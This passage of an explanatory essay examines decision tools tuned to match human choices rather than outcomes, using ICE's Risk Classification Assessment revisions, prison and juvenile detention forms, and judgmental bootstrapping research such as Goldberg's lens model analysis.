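# Decision tools tuned to match human choices instead of outcomes, and the errors this hides

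## What a decision tool can be trained to predict

A decision tool turns recorded facts about a case into a score or a recommendation. Some tools are paper forms on which an officer adds up points, and others are statistical models fitted to many thousands of past cases. Judges consult them when deciding whether to release people before trial, prisons use them to assign new arrivals to a custody level, and child protection agencies use them to help decide which phone calls need a home visit. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021), in *Fragile Algorithms and Fallible Decision-Makers*, date the first statistical models in criminal justice to the 1920s. By the time they wrote, one pre-trial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, was in use in parts of the United States where more than 66 million people live.

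The builder of a decision tool must choose its target, the recorded quantity the tool is trained to predict. The target can be what people decided in past cases or what happened afterwards. Switching between them may change only one column of the training data, but the two resulting tools can give opposite recommendations for the same person.

### One bail case

Suppose that police in New York arrest a man of 24 for theft. Within a day or two he stands before a judge, who can release him on his promise to return, attach conditions, ask for bail money or hold him until trial. To keep things simple, let the choice be release or detention. Under New York law the main risk for the judge to consider is that he will not come back to court. Four letters cover most of what matters here:

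- X stands for the facts in the tool's data: the charge, his age, his record, a court date he missed two years ago.
- Z stands for what only the judge has: the sister in the courtroom who offers him a room, his manner, his lawyer's account of the missed date.
- D is the decision, release or detention.
- Y is the outcome, here whether he came to court.

Ludwig and Mullainathan describe the tool's data as longer, because they cover more cases, and the judge's as wider, because they include more about each case. The outcome, Y, is also missing for some defendants. If the judge detains a defendant, nobody finds out whether he would have returned to court (the problem of selective labels).

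The four letters stand in for how likely the man was to flee, which no file contains. Jacobs and Wallach (2021), in *Measurement and Fairness*, call this a construct, an abstraction that people can't observe directly and have to infer from things they can. A recorded quantity used in its place is a proxy. Their simplest example is income as a proxy for socioeconomic status. In the bail case, the court's note of a missed date is an imperfect proxy for flight, because a man who left the state and a man whose bus broke down may get the same entry.

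*Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) is the source of the letters and uses Y* for the construct. Its Y is slightly broader than the one above and covers any recorded quantity that a model predicts in place of the construct, including a supervisor's performance review or a volunteer's rating of an online comment.

### Decisions, outcomes and records that people shape

The builder can fit the tool to D, to predict what a judge would do with this man, or to Y, to predict whether he would come to court. Both predictions can be accurate, but only the prediction of Y concerns what the law requires the judge to consider.

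Many records that look like outcomes depend heavily on what other people did, and arrests are the standard example. Jacobs and Wallach point out that COMPAS, a risk tool that US courts have used, defines reoffending as a new arrest within two years. But an offence that no officer notices leads to no arrest, and an officer can arrest someone who has done nothing. Ludwig and Mullainathan imagine a city where half of all arrests of minority residents are false and none of the arrests of white residents are, so an arrest record is weaker evidence of an offence for a minority resident than for a white one.

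Medical bills and clicks are like this too. Bills record the care people received, which may be less than they needed. *Measurement as governance in and for responsible AI* (2021) describes predicted clicks as one stand-in for attention and past salary as a stand-in for the quality of an employee. An employer who used salary this way would build existing pay gaps between men and women into its definition of a good worker.

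Outcomes differ from records of officials' decisions only by degree, depending on how much discretion the officials had. Even a missed court date needs a clerk to enter it. Ludwig and Mullainathan therefore suggest that builders worried about bias use serious offences, where officers may have less discretion, or convictions instead of arrests.

### Why designers pick the decision

The most obvious reason to train a tool on human decisions is that they are easier to get than outcomes. Every case has a decision, made the same day, while outcomes take months or much longer. One study that Ludwig and Mullainathan cite compared judges' predictions about 960 defendants in New Jersey with reoffending 20 years later. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, note that organisations routinely store past expert decisions,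 usually from one expert per case, whereas a fresh review by several experts requires an expensive panel.

Sometimes human judgments are the only practical training data. Tools that read medical scans learn from radiologists' diagnoses, and tools that flag hate speech learn from human readers' ratings, because no later event easily shows whether those judgments were right. De-Arteaga and colleagues add that when outcomes are recorded, builders tend to discard the experts' judgments.

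Another reason to tune a tool to human choices is to get staff to accept it. The Annie E. Casey Foundation (2006), a US charity that runs a programme to reduce the detention of children, published a guide for local agencies on building their own scoring forms. The guide calls the statistical method "exacting, time-consuming, and costly", and reports that only New York City had used it among the programme's sites. At the other sites, a group of local officials (judges, prosecutors, defenders, probation staff, police) borrowed risk factors from earlier research and decided by discussion how many points each should carry. One stated advantage was buy-in from people who still doubted the whole idea. Helping to write a form is not quite the same as finding that it matches one's own decisions, but the motive is similar, because staff ignore a tool they do not believe in.

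There is also an argument in principle against judging decisions by their outcomes. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) states it as "A good outcome is not the same as a good decision". A judge who releases a man with a one-in-twenty chance of fleeing has not made a mistake if the man flees. The argument is clearly right about a single case, but it is weaker against a tool fitted to the outcomes of 50,000 cases, where good and bad luck largely cancel out.

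People who make decisions often care about more than one result. A judge sentencing an offender may weigh remorse, culpability and what the offender deserves. The judge's decision may reflect all of these aims, but a record of later arrests shows none of them. Ludwig and Mullainathan call the distortion that comes from leaving out such aims omitted payoff bias. Bail is a simpler case because the judge has a narrower question to decide under the law.

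### Three ways of tuning a tool to decisions

The direct way to match human decisions is to train on them. The builder takes past cases and looks for a rule f that minimizes the total error between f(X) and the decision D. This rule is a model of the judge. If the builder replaces D with the outcome Y and uses only the cases where Y exists, the same software produces a forecast of outcomes.

An agency can also make a tool match staff decisions without any statistics, by changing the weights or thresholds until staff stop departing from its recommendations. The Casey Foundation's guide reprints a form from Santa Clara County, California, on which a small change would be enough. A score of 0 to 6 means release, 7 to 9 restricted release, and 10 or more detention. Felony drug possession earns 3 points, and being under the juvenile court's supervision for an earlier felony earns 5. A boy with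 both, and no other points, scores 8, so the form recommends restricted release. If staff usually detained such boys, lowering the detention threshold to 8 would bring the recommendation into line with their decisions.

Suppose that probation officers detain most such boys anyway. Each of these detentions is an override, a human decision that departs from the tool's recommendation. The agency could retrain its officers, or it could change the tool by raising the 5 to a 7 or lowering the detention threshold from 10 to 8. Either change to the tool would make it recommend detention, so the overrides would disappear without anyone learning whether these boys come to court.

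Hardyman and Austin (2021), in *Objective Prison Classification*, a guide funded by the US National Institute of Corrections, give 5 to 15 percent as the normal share of custody levels that staff set by discretionary override. They list high override rates among the issues that have led agencies to reassess and modify their systems. Very low rates also worry them, because staff who almost never override may have stopped using their judgment. The Casey Foundation offers a ceiling of 15 percent as an example, and warns that some sites miscalculate the rate. If 200 children arrive, 80 score low enough for release and staff detain 20 of those 80, the override rate is 25 percent. Some sites would divide by all 200 and report 10 percent.

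Changing a threshold tunes a tool to human decisions only if the agency makes the change to match those decisions. Chicago and Multnomah County, Oregon, raised their detention thresholds after a first test because detention had not fallen as planned. They were pursuing a policy goal, regardless of what staff usually decided. US immigration authorities, by contrast, adjusted a detention tool to bring it closer to what officers already decided. The Casey Foundation treats checking the form against outcomes as a separate, final step, done once the form is in use. It involves following the children who went home and counting new offences and missed court dates.

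Finally, selection can pull a tool towards D even if no version used D in training. This happens when a team builds several versions and keeps the one with the highest agreement rate, the share of cases in which the tool's recommendation matches the human decision.

*HumanDec* (2026) reports experiments on models that sort images into categories, with some versions trained on the categories people chose and others on the correct ones. The human-trained version was better at predicting people's choices on new images in 32 of 36 comparisons, and in the other four the difference was too small to tell which was better. The version trained on correct categories was more accurate in 22 comparisons and the human-trained version in two, with no clear difference in the other 12. A team choosing the version that best predicted people would often have chosen a different one from a team choosing the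 most accurate. Images are an easy setting for such a test because the correct answers are known, while in a bail court nobody has all of them.

### Noise and systematic error

Human decisions go wrong in two ways, through random error and through shared bias. Jacobs and Wallach illustrate the difference with measurements of height. If you measure someone's height many times with a ruler, each reading is slightly off because the angle varies or your eye slips, but the errors go in both directions, so the average approaches the true height. On dating websites, men and women both overstate their height, men more often and by more, so the average of ten thousand profiles is very stable but too high. If each reading is h + b + e, where h is the true height, b is the bias the readings share and e is random error, averaging removes e but leaves b unchanged.

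In human decisions, e is noise, meaning variation that has nothing to do with the merits of the case. Ludwig and Mullainathan collect examples. Louisiana judges handed out sentences about 6 percent longer after upset losses by the state university's football team. Defendants do not choose their judge, yet in New York City the most lenient fifth of judges released defendants before trial at a rate nearly 25 percentage points higher than the least lenient fifth did.

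Systematic error, the counterpart of b, is a mistake that people make in the same direction in similar cases. If nearly every judge took nervousness as a sign that a defendant would flee, but nervous defendants returned to court as reliably as calm ones, those judges would agree with one another and all be wrong. Ludwig and Mullainathan report that judges make predictable errors of this kind in real pre-trial decisions, releasing many high-risk people and jailing low-risk ones.

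Noise is much the easier of the two to detect, because two officers can be given the same file and their decisions compared. Hardyman and Austin recommend a test like this for prison forms. Several staff members rescore the same 25 to 50 cases, and the system passes as reliable if they agree on at least 80 percent of the risk-factor scores and 90 percent of the custody levels. The test does not measure whether the custody levels are right, which they call validity, so officers who share a mistake can still pass. De-Arteaga and colleagues, who want tools to learn from experts where the experts are consistent, acknowledge that this consistency may come from shared false beliefs, and that the data alone cannot rule this out unless one assumes that the experts were aiming only at the recorded outcome.

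### What agreement might mean

In a report for the Nebraska Supreme Court (2015), the state's juvenile detention form seemed to predict accurately which children would break the law again or miss court, but staff overrode it 45 percent of the time. By the prison guide's standard, the form urgently needs repair. It could equally be that the form is sound and staff detain too many children. The overrides also make the evidence harder to interpret, because they changed which children went home.

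Ludwig and Mullainathan give two possible explanations for a disagreement between judge and tool. The judge may know something in Z that would have changed the tool's recommendation had it been in the data. Or the judge may have drawn the wrong conclusion from that information, so that the tool was right with less of it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, start from the same uncertainty about whether overrides add valuable private information or bring back the human mistakes the tool was meant to prevent. An agency that rewrites its form until the overrides stop will raise its agreement rate in either case, so a high rate doesn't by itself show that the tool is accurate.

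## How US immigration authorities adjusted a detention tool to match officers

In 2012 Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the US agency that detains and deports people, began using a tool called the Risk Classification Assessment (RCA). It scores each person's danger to the public and risk of flight, then recommends whether to detain them during their immigration case. ICE revised the tool in January 2014, partly to match the decisions its officers were already making, and the share of recommendations that officers overrode fell from 21.9 percent to 7.6 percent.

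ICE had adopted the tool after criticism that it detained too many people. Immigration detention is a civil measure rather than a criminal punishment, and the Supreme Court has accepted it as a way to stop people from fleeing or harming others. A 2009 ICE study, the Schriro Report, recommended a risk tool so that the agency could reserve detention for people who posed a serious risk. Koulish writes in *Immigration Detention in the Risk Classification Assessment Era* (2018) that ICE adapted the tool from criminal justice, where similar tools had lowered pretrial detention. ICE tried it in Baltimore and Washington from July 2012, and every field office had it by the end of January 2013. It then guided decisions about 350,000 to 450,000 people a year.

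For years ICE kept the scoring rules secret. In 2014 a group of lawyers and scholars requested them under the Freedom of Information Act, and ICE's parent, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), replied that it had no such records. The group sued and eventually received more than 1,700 pages of rules, training material and internal messages. *Manipulating Risk* (Evans and Koulish, 2020) uses these records to reconstruct the tool and its changes. The records list 19 versions up to 2016, though most differ only slightly.

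### The 2012 scoring

An officer completes the RCA while booking someone into custody. The danger score, which ICE calls risk to public safety, comes mainly from criminal records. The charge that brought the person to ICE adds 2 points if the tool classes it as low severity, 4 if moderate, 6 if high and 7 if highest. The most serious earlier conviction adds points on the same scale, but fewer as the conviction ages. A low-severity conviction adds 2 points in its first five years, 1 point in the next five and none after ten.

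Other convictions, violent charges, open warrants for violent crimes and past escapes could add more points. A charge of drunk driving or domestic violence added 7 points whatever its severity class, as many as a charge of intentional homicide. Suspected gang membership also added 7. In the first version, a total of 0 to 4 meant low danger, 5 to 11 medium, and 12 or more high.

The flight score added points for signs that a person might disappear and subtracted points for ties to the community. Having no stable address and having no family or community support each added 2 points. Living with close family, six months at the same address, and a valid identity document each subtracted 1. A spouse or child with US citizenship subtracted 2. A score of −5 or lower meant low flight risk, −4 to 1 meant medium, and 2 or more meant high.

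For example, police might arrest a man for driving without a licence and hand him over to ICE. He has one previous conviction, for the same offence two years earlier. The tool adds 2 points for the new charge and 2 for the old conviction, so his danger score is 4, the top of the low range. He has lived for several years with his wife, a US citizen, and has a valid passport. The tool subtracts 1 point for living with family, 1 for the address, 2 for his wife's citizenship and 1 for the passport, so his flight score is −5, just inside the low range.

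A grid turned the two levels into a recommendation. The tool recommended release under supervision for anyone low on both, such as the driver. For anyone high on either, it recommended detention with the option of a bond, a payment that lets the person leave. It set the bond at $1,000 for each point of the two scores combined. For everyone else, it returned "supervisor to determine" instead of a recommendation.

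The tool had separate rules for two groups. It usually recommended holding people without bond, whatever their scores, if the law required ICE to detain them. For most people with a "special vulnerability", such as a serious illness, a pregnancy or sole care of a child, it left the decision to the supervisor.

A supervisor made the final decision in every case and had to type a reason to override a recommendation. When the tool returned "supervisor to determine", the supervisor could detain or release the person without giving a reason, and neither choice counted as an override.

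### Which recommendations supervisors rejected

The override figures come from *U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)*, a 2015 report by the Office of Inspector General, the internal watchdog of the Department of Homeland Security. The report compares the tool's recommendations with the final decisions in 228,095 cases from July 2012 to December 2013.

| RCA recommendation | Held without bond | Held, bond allowed | Released | Total |
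|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold without bond | 117,291 | 226 | 2,157 | 119,674 |
| Hold, bond allowed | 42,957 | 17,933 | 4,002 | 64,892 |
| Release | 252 | 267 | 1,039 | 1,558 |
| Supervisor to determine | 17,573 | 12,010 | 12,388 | 41,971 |

Supervisors overrode 49,861 of the tool's recommendations. That is 21.9 percent of all cases, and 26.8 percent of the cases where the tool made a recommendation.

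About 87 percent of the overrides made the result harsher. In nearly all of these, the supervisor refused a bond that the tool would have allowed. Supervisors did this to two thirds of the people for whom the tool recommended a bond. The tool recommended release in only 1,558 cases, fewer than one in a hundred, and supervisors detained a third of those people anyway.

An ICE presentation from early 2013, which Evans and Koulish obtained, gives the two main reasons for overrides. The larger was expedited removal, a procedure in which officers can deport someone without a hearing. The law requires ICE to detain people in this procedure, but the tool scored them like everyone else and often recommended a bond. The supervisors who overrode those recommendations were right about the law, and their overrides exposed a real fault in the tool. By August 2013 ICE had changed the tool to recommend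 detention without bond in all such cases.

Drunk driving was the next most common reason for overriding the tool. In roughly 30 percent of cases with such a charge or conviction, supervisors refused a bond that the tool would have allowed. The law did not settle whether the supervisors or the tool were right. ICE told government auditors that some field offices detained all drunk drivers automatically while others set a standard bond of $25,000, so whether the tool was overridden could depend on which office handled the case. The presentation proposed checking that the tool scored these cases according to ICE policy, with "scoring changes, if necessary".

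### The January 2014 revision

ICE headquarters announced the new scoring in a memo to its field offices. The aims included matching ICE's priorities and "the actual Detain/Release decisions currently being generated" by the staff who used the tool. ICE expected "a decrease in the number of times supervisors need to override RCA recommendations". It also promised to give criminal records more weight, so that fewer people would score as low danger.

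The revision first changed the severity classes of some offenses. ICE moved petty larceny and illegal re-entry from moderate to low, and domestic violence, prostitution and possession of drugs other than marijuana from low to moderate. The points for each class stayed the same, so a drug possession conviction from the past five years rose from 2 points to 4.

ICE then lowered the danger thresholds. Low danger now ended at 3 points instead of 4, medium ran from 4 to 8, and high began at 9 instead of 12. This reclassified people whose scores had not changed.

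ICE also gave family and community ties more weight in scoring flight risk. Living with close family, six months at one address, and a citizen spouse or child now subtracted 3 points each. Some signs of flight risk, such as breaching a bond, added 2 points instead of 1. The low range became much easier to reach because it now covered scores of −2 or below, instead of −5 or below. The high range now covered scores of 3 or above, instead of 2 or above.

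Finally, ICE changed four of the nine cells in the grid. In the table below, the 2012 recommendation comes before the arrow and the 2014 one after it. "Bond" means detention with a bond allowed, and "no bond" means detention without one.

| Flight risk | Low danger | Medium danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | release → release | supervisor → supervisor | bond → bond |
| Medium | supervisor → release | supervisor → supervisor | bond → no bond |
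| High | bond → supervisor | bond → bond | bond → no bond |

The man with two licence offences still has 4 danger points, but 4 now counts as medium. His flight score has improved from −5 to −10 because his family and address count for more, but this makes no difference because he was already in the low range. His recommendation changes from "release" to "supervisor to determine". A supervisor who detained him in 2013 would have had to explain the override, but after January 2014 the same decision needed no explanation and wasn't counted in the override rate.

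Overrides of release recommendations were only about 1 percent of the total, though. A more typical override involved a bond. Suppose police arrest a man for drunk driving (7 danger points), and he has a recent traffic conviction (2 points). He has no stable address and no family support, so his flight score is 4. Under the 2012 rules, these scores made him a medium danger and a high flight risk, and the tool recommended detention with a bond of $13,000. Many supervisors would have refused the bond. Under the 2014 rules, 9 danger points meant high danger, so the tool recommended detention without bond, as those supervisors would have done.

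Some changes favoured release. For example, a woman with no criminal record who had a valid identity document and had lived with her parents for a year would have had a flight score of −4 under the old rules. That was a medium risk, so the tool would have left the decision to the supervisor. Under the new rules she would have scored −8, and the tool would have recommended release. The revision also gave supervisors more room to release some people who had returned after deportation, if they had a special vulnerability and did not score as a high danger. Evans and Koulish describe the aim as more detention recommendations for people with criminal records and more release recommendations for people with community ties and no record. Both kinds of change could reduce overrides.

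### The override rate after the revision

From January to August 2014, supervisors overrode the tool in 7.6 percent of cases. The prison classification guide's rule of thumb treats 5 to 15 percent as normal, so by that standard a tool that had been overridden too often was now working well. ICE officials told DHS OIG that they had lowered the rate by adjusting the scoring and the decision rules.

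Over the same period, the share of cases in which the tool made no recommendation, as with the unlicensed driver, also fell, from 18.4 to 15.7 percent. A rise in such cases therefore does not explain the drop in overrides. Excluding them, the override rate fell from 26.8 to about 9 percent, because the tool was now recommending what supervisors did much more often.

The January revision explains only part of this fall. The 21.9 percent covers a period that began more than a year before ICE fixed the expedited removal cases, which had been the largest source of overrides. ICE attributed the lower rate to the changes of August 2013 and January 2014 together, and the published figures do not separate their effects. Part of the fall therefore came from correcting a legal mistake, and part from following supervisors' preferences about bonds and criminal records. The second part is not evidence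 of greater accuracy, because ICE had adjusted the tool to agree more often with supervisors, and the override rate measures only that agreement.

### Where officers still disagreed

In *The Human Factor*, Koulish and Calvo (2019) studied the objections in more detail, using records of 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016. They counted officers' and supervisors' written objections to a recommendation, which they call dissent. They mainly compare version 2.3, which ICE used after the 2012 election, with version 6.3, which it used from May 2015 until at least the end of October 2016.

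| Version | Dissent, low danger rating | Dissent, high danger rating | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3 | 32.6% | 17.8% | 14.9 points |
| 6.3 | 20.3% | 1.7% | 18.6 points |

By version 6.3, almost nobody objected when the tool rated a person as a high danger, but one in five still objected when it rated someone as a low danger. Objections to both ratings had become less common, but the gap between them had grown. Version 6.3 also included a large revision from February 2015, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the January 2014 change.

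Koulish and Calvo use this gap to measure what they call punitive bias, a greater readiness to object to low ratings than to high ones. After they adjusted for the mix of cases and each office's workload, part of the gap remained, at 4.7 points in version 2.3 and 9.9 in version 6.3. Their data do not include court attendance or later offences, so they do not support the word "bias". Officers might have objected to low ratings because they knew something that the tool left out. But the officers did lean toward higher ratings, and the tool would move the same way if ICE kept adjusting it to match their decisions.

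Some other findings are hard to explain by anything officers knew about the cases. Under version 6.3, officers dissented from low ratings more often on Thursdays and less often on Fridays. Overall dissent rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached, although the scoring rules had not changed.

On 26 September 2016, the ICE officers' union endorsed Donald Trump for president. Officers objected to 43.5 percent of low danger ratings the next day and 53.1 percent the day after, compared with an average of 26 percent over the 44 days around the endorsement. The spike was short, and each day's figure rests on few cases (the average was about 115 low ratings a day). Still, the people in custody had not suddenly become more dangerous. If ICE had tuned the tool to match that week's decisions, it would have built some of the officers' reaction to the news into it.

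### What ICE measured

When DHS OIG recommended that ICE find ways to measure the tool's accuracy and effectiveness, ICE replied that it already did so by tracking how many assessments each office completed, what the tool recommended, what officers decided, and how often they overrode it. ICE had also compared recommendations with decisions for every crime category and flight factor, and used the results to estimate the effect of possible changes. It added that some overrides were expected and even desirable because supervisors had to keep their discretion.

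According to ICE, the RCA's main purpose was to make decisions more consistent and transparent and to bring field offices into line with the agency's policies and priorities. On this account, a low override rate is a reasonable sign of success because it means that headquarters and the field offices agree. But in January 2014 headquarters reached agreement by changing the tool to fit the field offices, which conflicts with the aim of bringing those offices into line with headquarters.

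DHS OIG also criticized ICE's measures, which tested whether officers completed the form and whether the recommendations matched "the decisions officers would already make". ICE did not track whether the people it recommended for release later absconded, or whether immigration judges offered bonds to people it had refused to release. ICE objected that it had never meant the tool to predict judges' rulings or a detainee's ability to pay. That objection is fair, but it does not cover absconding, because the tool gives every person a flight risk score.

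Evans and Koulish requested data validating the choice of risk factors and their weights, and the evidence behind each later change. They received neither. According to an ICE guide, the method follows "current industry standard risk assessment techniques", but the released records do not explain what the standard was. They also contain no sign that ICE adjusted the scoring after checking who fled or committed a crime. This does not quite prove that no such study existed, because the department's formal certificate that it had handed over everything covered other subjects. But the lack of records, together with the inspector's finding that ICE did not track absconding, makes a hidden validation study unlikely.

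The records also contain an apparent error that overrides were poorly suited to reveal. The tool treated people facing deportation for violating a protection order as if the law required their detention, which it does not. Supervisors had noticed the mistake with expedited removal because they knew the rule and the tool did not follow it. In these cases, the screen showed detention as compulsory, so a supervisor who believed it would have accepted the recommendation, and the case would have counted as agreement. Evans and Koulish think the error may have affected thousands of people.

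They also point to the scoring of drunk driving as a sign that ICE's own designers didn't treat the danger points as a true measure of danger. A drunk driving charge added 7 points to the score used to decide whether to detain someone. The score used to set a security level inside the detention centre left out these special points and counted the charge by its severity class, which was low in 2012. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a drunk driver can be a serious danger on the road and none in a dormitory, which may justify the different scoring. Showing whether 7 points was too many would require records of what drivers did after release.

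### The changes of 2015 and 2017

In its next large revision, in February 2015, ICE rewrote the scoring to match the new deportation priorities President Obama had announced in November 2014, rather than officers' decisions or evidence about who fled. An internal guide listed each priority group beside the recommendation its members would usually receive.

The flight score changed most. Crossing the border without permission after 1 January 2014, a date taken from the president's policy, now added 14 points, and 9 were enough for a high flight risk. Past absconding and breached bonds no longer counted, and the tool stopped recommending bonds for anyone. A recent arrival who had never missed an appointment could therefore score as a higher flight risk than a long-term resident who had once absconded.

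This revision also included lenient changes. ICE created a "lowest" severity class worth no points and put most traffic offences in it. If the unlicensed driver had entered the country before 2014 and had no deportation order, the tool would again have recommended releasing him. Its recommendation would have changed twice in 13 months without any change in his record.

Koulish and Calvo interpret the changes up to 2015 as a gradual surrender to the officers' harsher views. That interpretation fits the January 2014 memo, which names officers' decisions as a target. It fits the February 2015 revision less well, since the documents from that revision refer to the president's priorities. Officers may have welcomed parts of the revision, but ICE could have written it without looking at their decisions.

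In 2017, under President Trump, ICE stopped the tool from recommending release, even for people with the lowest possible scores. The tool could still recommend detention or refer a case to a supervisor. The change again followed policy, and this time it made it possible to see how much the tool influenced officers.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, used the suddenness of the change to measure its effect. Enforcement policy and the mix of people in custody usually shift over weeks or months, but the recommendation disappeared all at once, so a sharp drop in releases at that moment would suggest that the tool was the cause. Releases fell from about 10 percent of all decisions to about 5 percent. Officers followed the tool's detention recommendations only slightly less often than before, and supervisors became more likely to overrule officers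 who departed from the tool to order a release.

The result complicates the story of 2014. Supervisors had rejected tens of thousands of the tool's bond recommendations, so they were clearly willing to ignore it. Yet when the tool stopped recommending release, many fewer people were released. The tool was adjusted to match officers' decisions, but it also influenced those decisions. When staff see a tool's advice before they decide, and the tool is then tuned to match their decisions, some of the resulting agreement may reflect the tool's own earlier advice.

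In *Velesaca v. Decker*, a class action filed in federal court in 2020, detainees argued that ICE's New York office had in practice stopped releasing people, however low their risk. That year, Judge Alvin Hellerstein issued a preliminary injunction (a temporary order made before a full trial) requiring the office to end the practice and assess each person individually. He did not have to decide whether the RCA's scores were accurate. A follow-up report in the online archive accompanying Evans and Koulish also describes blanket detention of low-risk immigrants in the New York City area, and argues that officers manipulated the tool to achieve this.

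ICE kept using the tool after both administrations. In June 2024, HSToday, a homeland security trade publication, summarised a new inspector general's audit, which found that ICE had skipped the assessment for 33 percent of the people it detained and that nine of its 25 field offices had completed fewer than three quarters of those required. ICE had also released 3 percent of the people whom the tool recommended detaining, including 11,608 with a high flight risk rating and 328 with a high danger rating. Like the figures from ten years earlier, these count completed forms and departures from the tool's advice, so they don't show how many of those 11,608 people fled.

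## Which human errors a model of the judge removes and which it keeps

ICE changed its tool's points and thresholds by hand, with several aims at once. Psychologists have long studied a purer way of copying decisions, in which they fit a model of the judge to one person's judgments and then use it in that person's place. They call this judgmental bootstrapping, which is different from bootstrapping in statistics. *Judgmental Bootstrapping* (Armstrong, 2001) describes it as turning an expert's rules into a quantitative model that applies them consistently.

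The model is fitted to a person's judgments, not to outcomes, yet it usually predicts outcomes slightly better than that person does because it removes the noise from their judgments. It keeps the person's systematic errors. An equation from the 1960s shows how much each kind of error reduces accuracy.

### The lens model equation

The psychologist Egon Brunswik proposed the lens model, in which a judgment and an outcome both depend on the same visible facts, or cues. *A Critical Meta-Analysis of Lens Model Studies in Human Judgment and Decision-Making* (Kaufmann, Reips and Wittmann, 2013) illustrates the model with physicians who examined biopsy slides from patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer. The cues were features of the slides, the judgment was how severe the disease looked, and the outcome was how many months the patient lived. In the bail case, the cues are the facts in X, the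 judgment is the judge's estimate of the risk of flight, and the outcome is whether the defendant came to court.

The equation measures accuracy as a correlation, which is 0 when judgments and outcomes are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall together perfectly:

r_a = G·R_e·R_s + C·√(1−R_e²)·√(1−R_s²)

To calculate the terms, a researcher fits two linear models to the same cues, one to predict the outcomes and the other to predict the person's judgments. A linear model multiplies each cue by a weight and adds up the results, much as a detention form adds up points.

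- r_a is the person's accuracy, the correlation between the judgments and the outcomes.
- R_e is the predictability of the outcomes, the correlation between the outcomes and the best linear model of them.
- R_s is the person's consistency, the correlation between the judgments and the model of the person. It falls when the person judges similar cases differently.
- G is the match between the two models, the correlation between their predictions. It falls when the person gives some cues too much weight and others too little.
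- C is the correlation between what the two models leave unexplained. It is positive when the person makes good use of something the linear models miss.

The first half of the equation covers what the person gets right by weighing the cues, and the second half covers everything else.

Goldberg (1970), in *Man Versus Model of Man*, used the equation to work out when a model of a person will be more accurate than the person. The model applies the same weights every time, so its R_s is 1. That makes √(1−R_s²) zero, which removes the second term of the equation and leaves G·R_e.

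Suppose that a bail judge has a G of 0.7, an R_s of 0.8 and a C of 0.1, and that R_e is 0.8.

| Predictor | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Model of the judge | 0.7 × 0.8 | 0.56 |
| Model fitted to outcomes | R_e | 0.80 |

Replacing the judge with the model adds about 0.08. The judge's poor weights still cost 0.24, because the model has copied them.

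G cannot be inferred from R_s. Suppose a court has no outcome data and must choose which of two judges to copy. The first has an R_s of 0.95 and a G of 0.4, and the second has an R_s of 0.7 and a G of 0.9. If the court chooses the model that matches its judge's decisions more closely, it will choose the model of the first judge, which has an accuracy of only 0.32, over the model of the second, which has an accuracy of 0.72.

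The equation also does not capture constant bias. If a judge overestimates every defendant's risk by 20 percentage points, the correlation with outcomes stays the same, because the gaps between the estimates have not changed. A model fitted to those estimates will also be 20 points too high. With a fixed threshold for detention, both the judge and the model would detain people who should be released.

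### Twenty-nine psychologists and their models

Goldberg tested the idea on ratings he could check against patients' diagnoses. The psychologist Paul Meehl had collected personality test results from 861 psychiatric patients at seven US hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate every patient from least to most psychotic using only the test's 11 scores. Goldberg then fitted a linear model to each psychologist's ratings.

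| Predictor | Correlation with the diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Typical psychologist | 0.28 |
| Model of the typical psychologist | 0.31 |
| Average rating of all 29 psychologists | 0.35 |
| Model of the average rating | 0.33 |
| Best linear model of the diagnoses | 0.46 |

The model was more accurate than the psychologist in 86 percent of comparisons. A model can look more accurate than it is when researchers test it on the cases they used to build it, so Goldberg also built models from a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest. The model was still more accurate in 72 percent of those comparisons.

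The model improved accuracy by only 0.03 for the typical psychologist, and it kept the errors in the psychologists' weights, which lowered accuracy by 0.15. Averaging all 29 ratings also removes noise, so a model of the average had little left to remove and did slightly worse than the average itself. Consistency rose from 0.77 for the typical psychologist to 0.89 for the average, but G rose only from 0.68 to 0.72. If each psychologist had made different mistakes about the weights, averaging should have cancelled most of them, so the psychologists evidently shared many of the same mistakes.

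Goldberg quotes the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser, who warned in 1965 that a model will also use poor weights if the judges have "common misconceptions about the validity of any of the information".

He also looked for a way to choose the best psychologist to copy without using the diagnoses. Consistency did not help, since it was unrelated to accuracy. Agreement with the group was a safe but limited guide, because models of psychologists who were close to the average did about as well as the average, while models of the others did either much better or much worse.

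The "outcome" in this study was a diagnosis that other clinicians had made with more information. The study therefore measured how well the psychologists and their models predicted those clinicians' judgments, which may have contained errors.

### Admissions, and a test with random weights

*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) reports a similar result for graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. In 1969 the psychology faculty rated 111 students who had entered the programme between 1964 and 1967. The admissions committee's original ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with these later ratings, and a model of the committee had a correlation of 0.25. The committee's figure is uncertain because it is based on only 23 students, as the rating scale had changed from year to year. The data also cover only admitted students, so they don't show how rejected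 applicants would have done.

A model of an expert might succeed because it captures the expert's knowledge of how much each fact matters, or merely because it is consistent. To separate these explanations, Dawes and his colleague Bernard Corrigan built 10,000 models with random weights for each task and averaged their accuracy. They made sure only that each fact counted in the right direction, so that better grades, for instance, always helped an applicant.

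| Prediction task | Person | Model of the person | Random weights | Equal weights | Model fitted to outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, predicted by Illinois students | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, predicted by Oregon students | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty ratings, predicted by Oregon's committee | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

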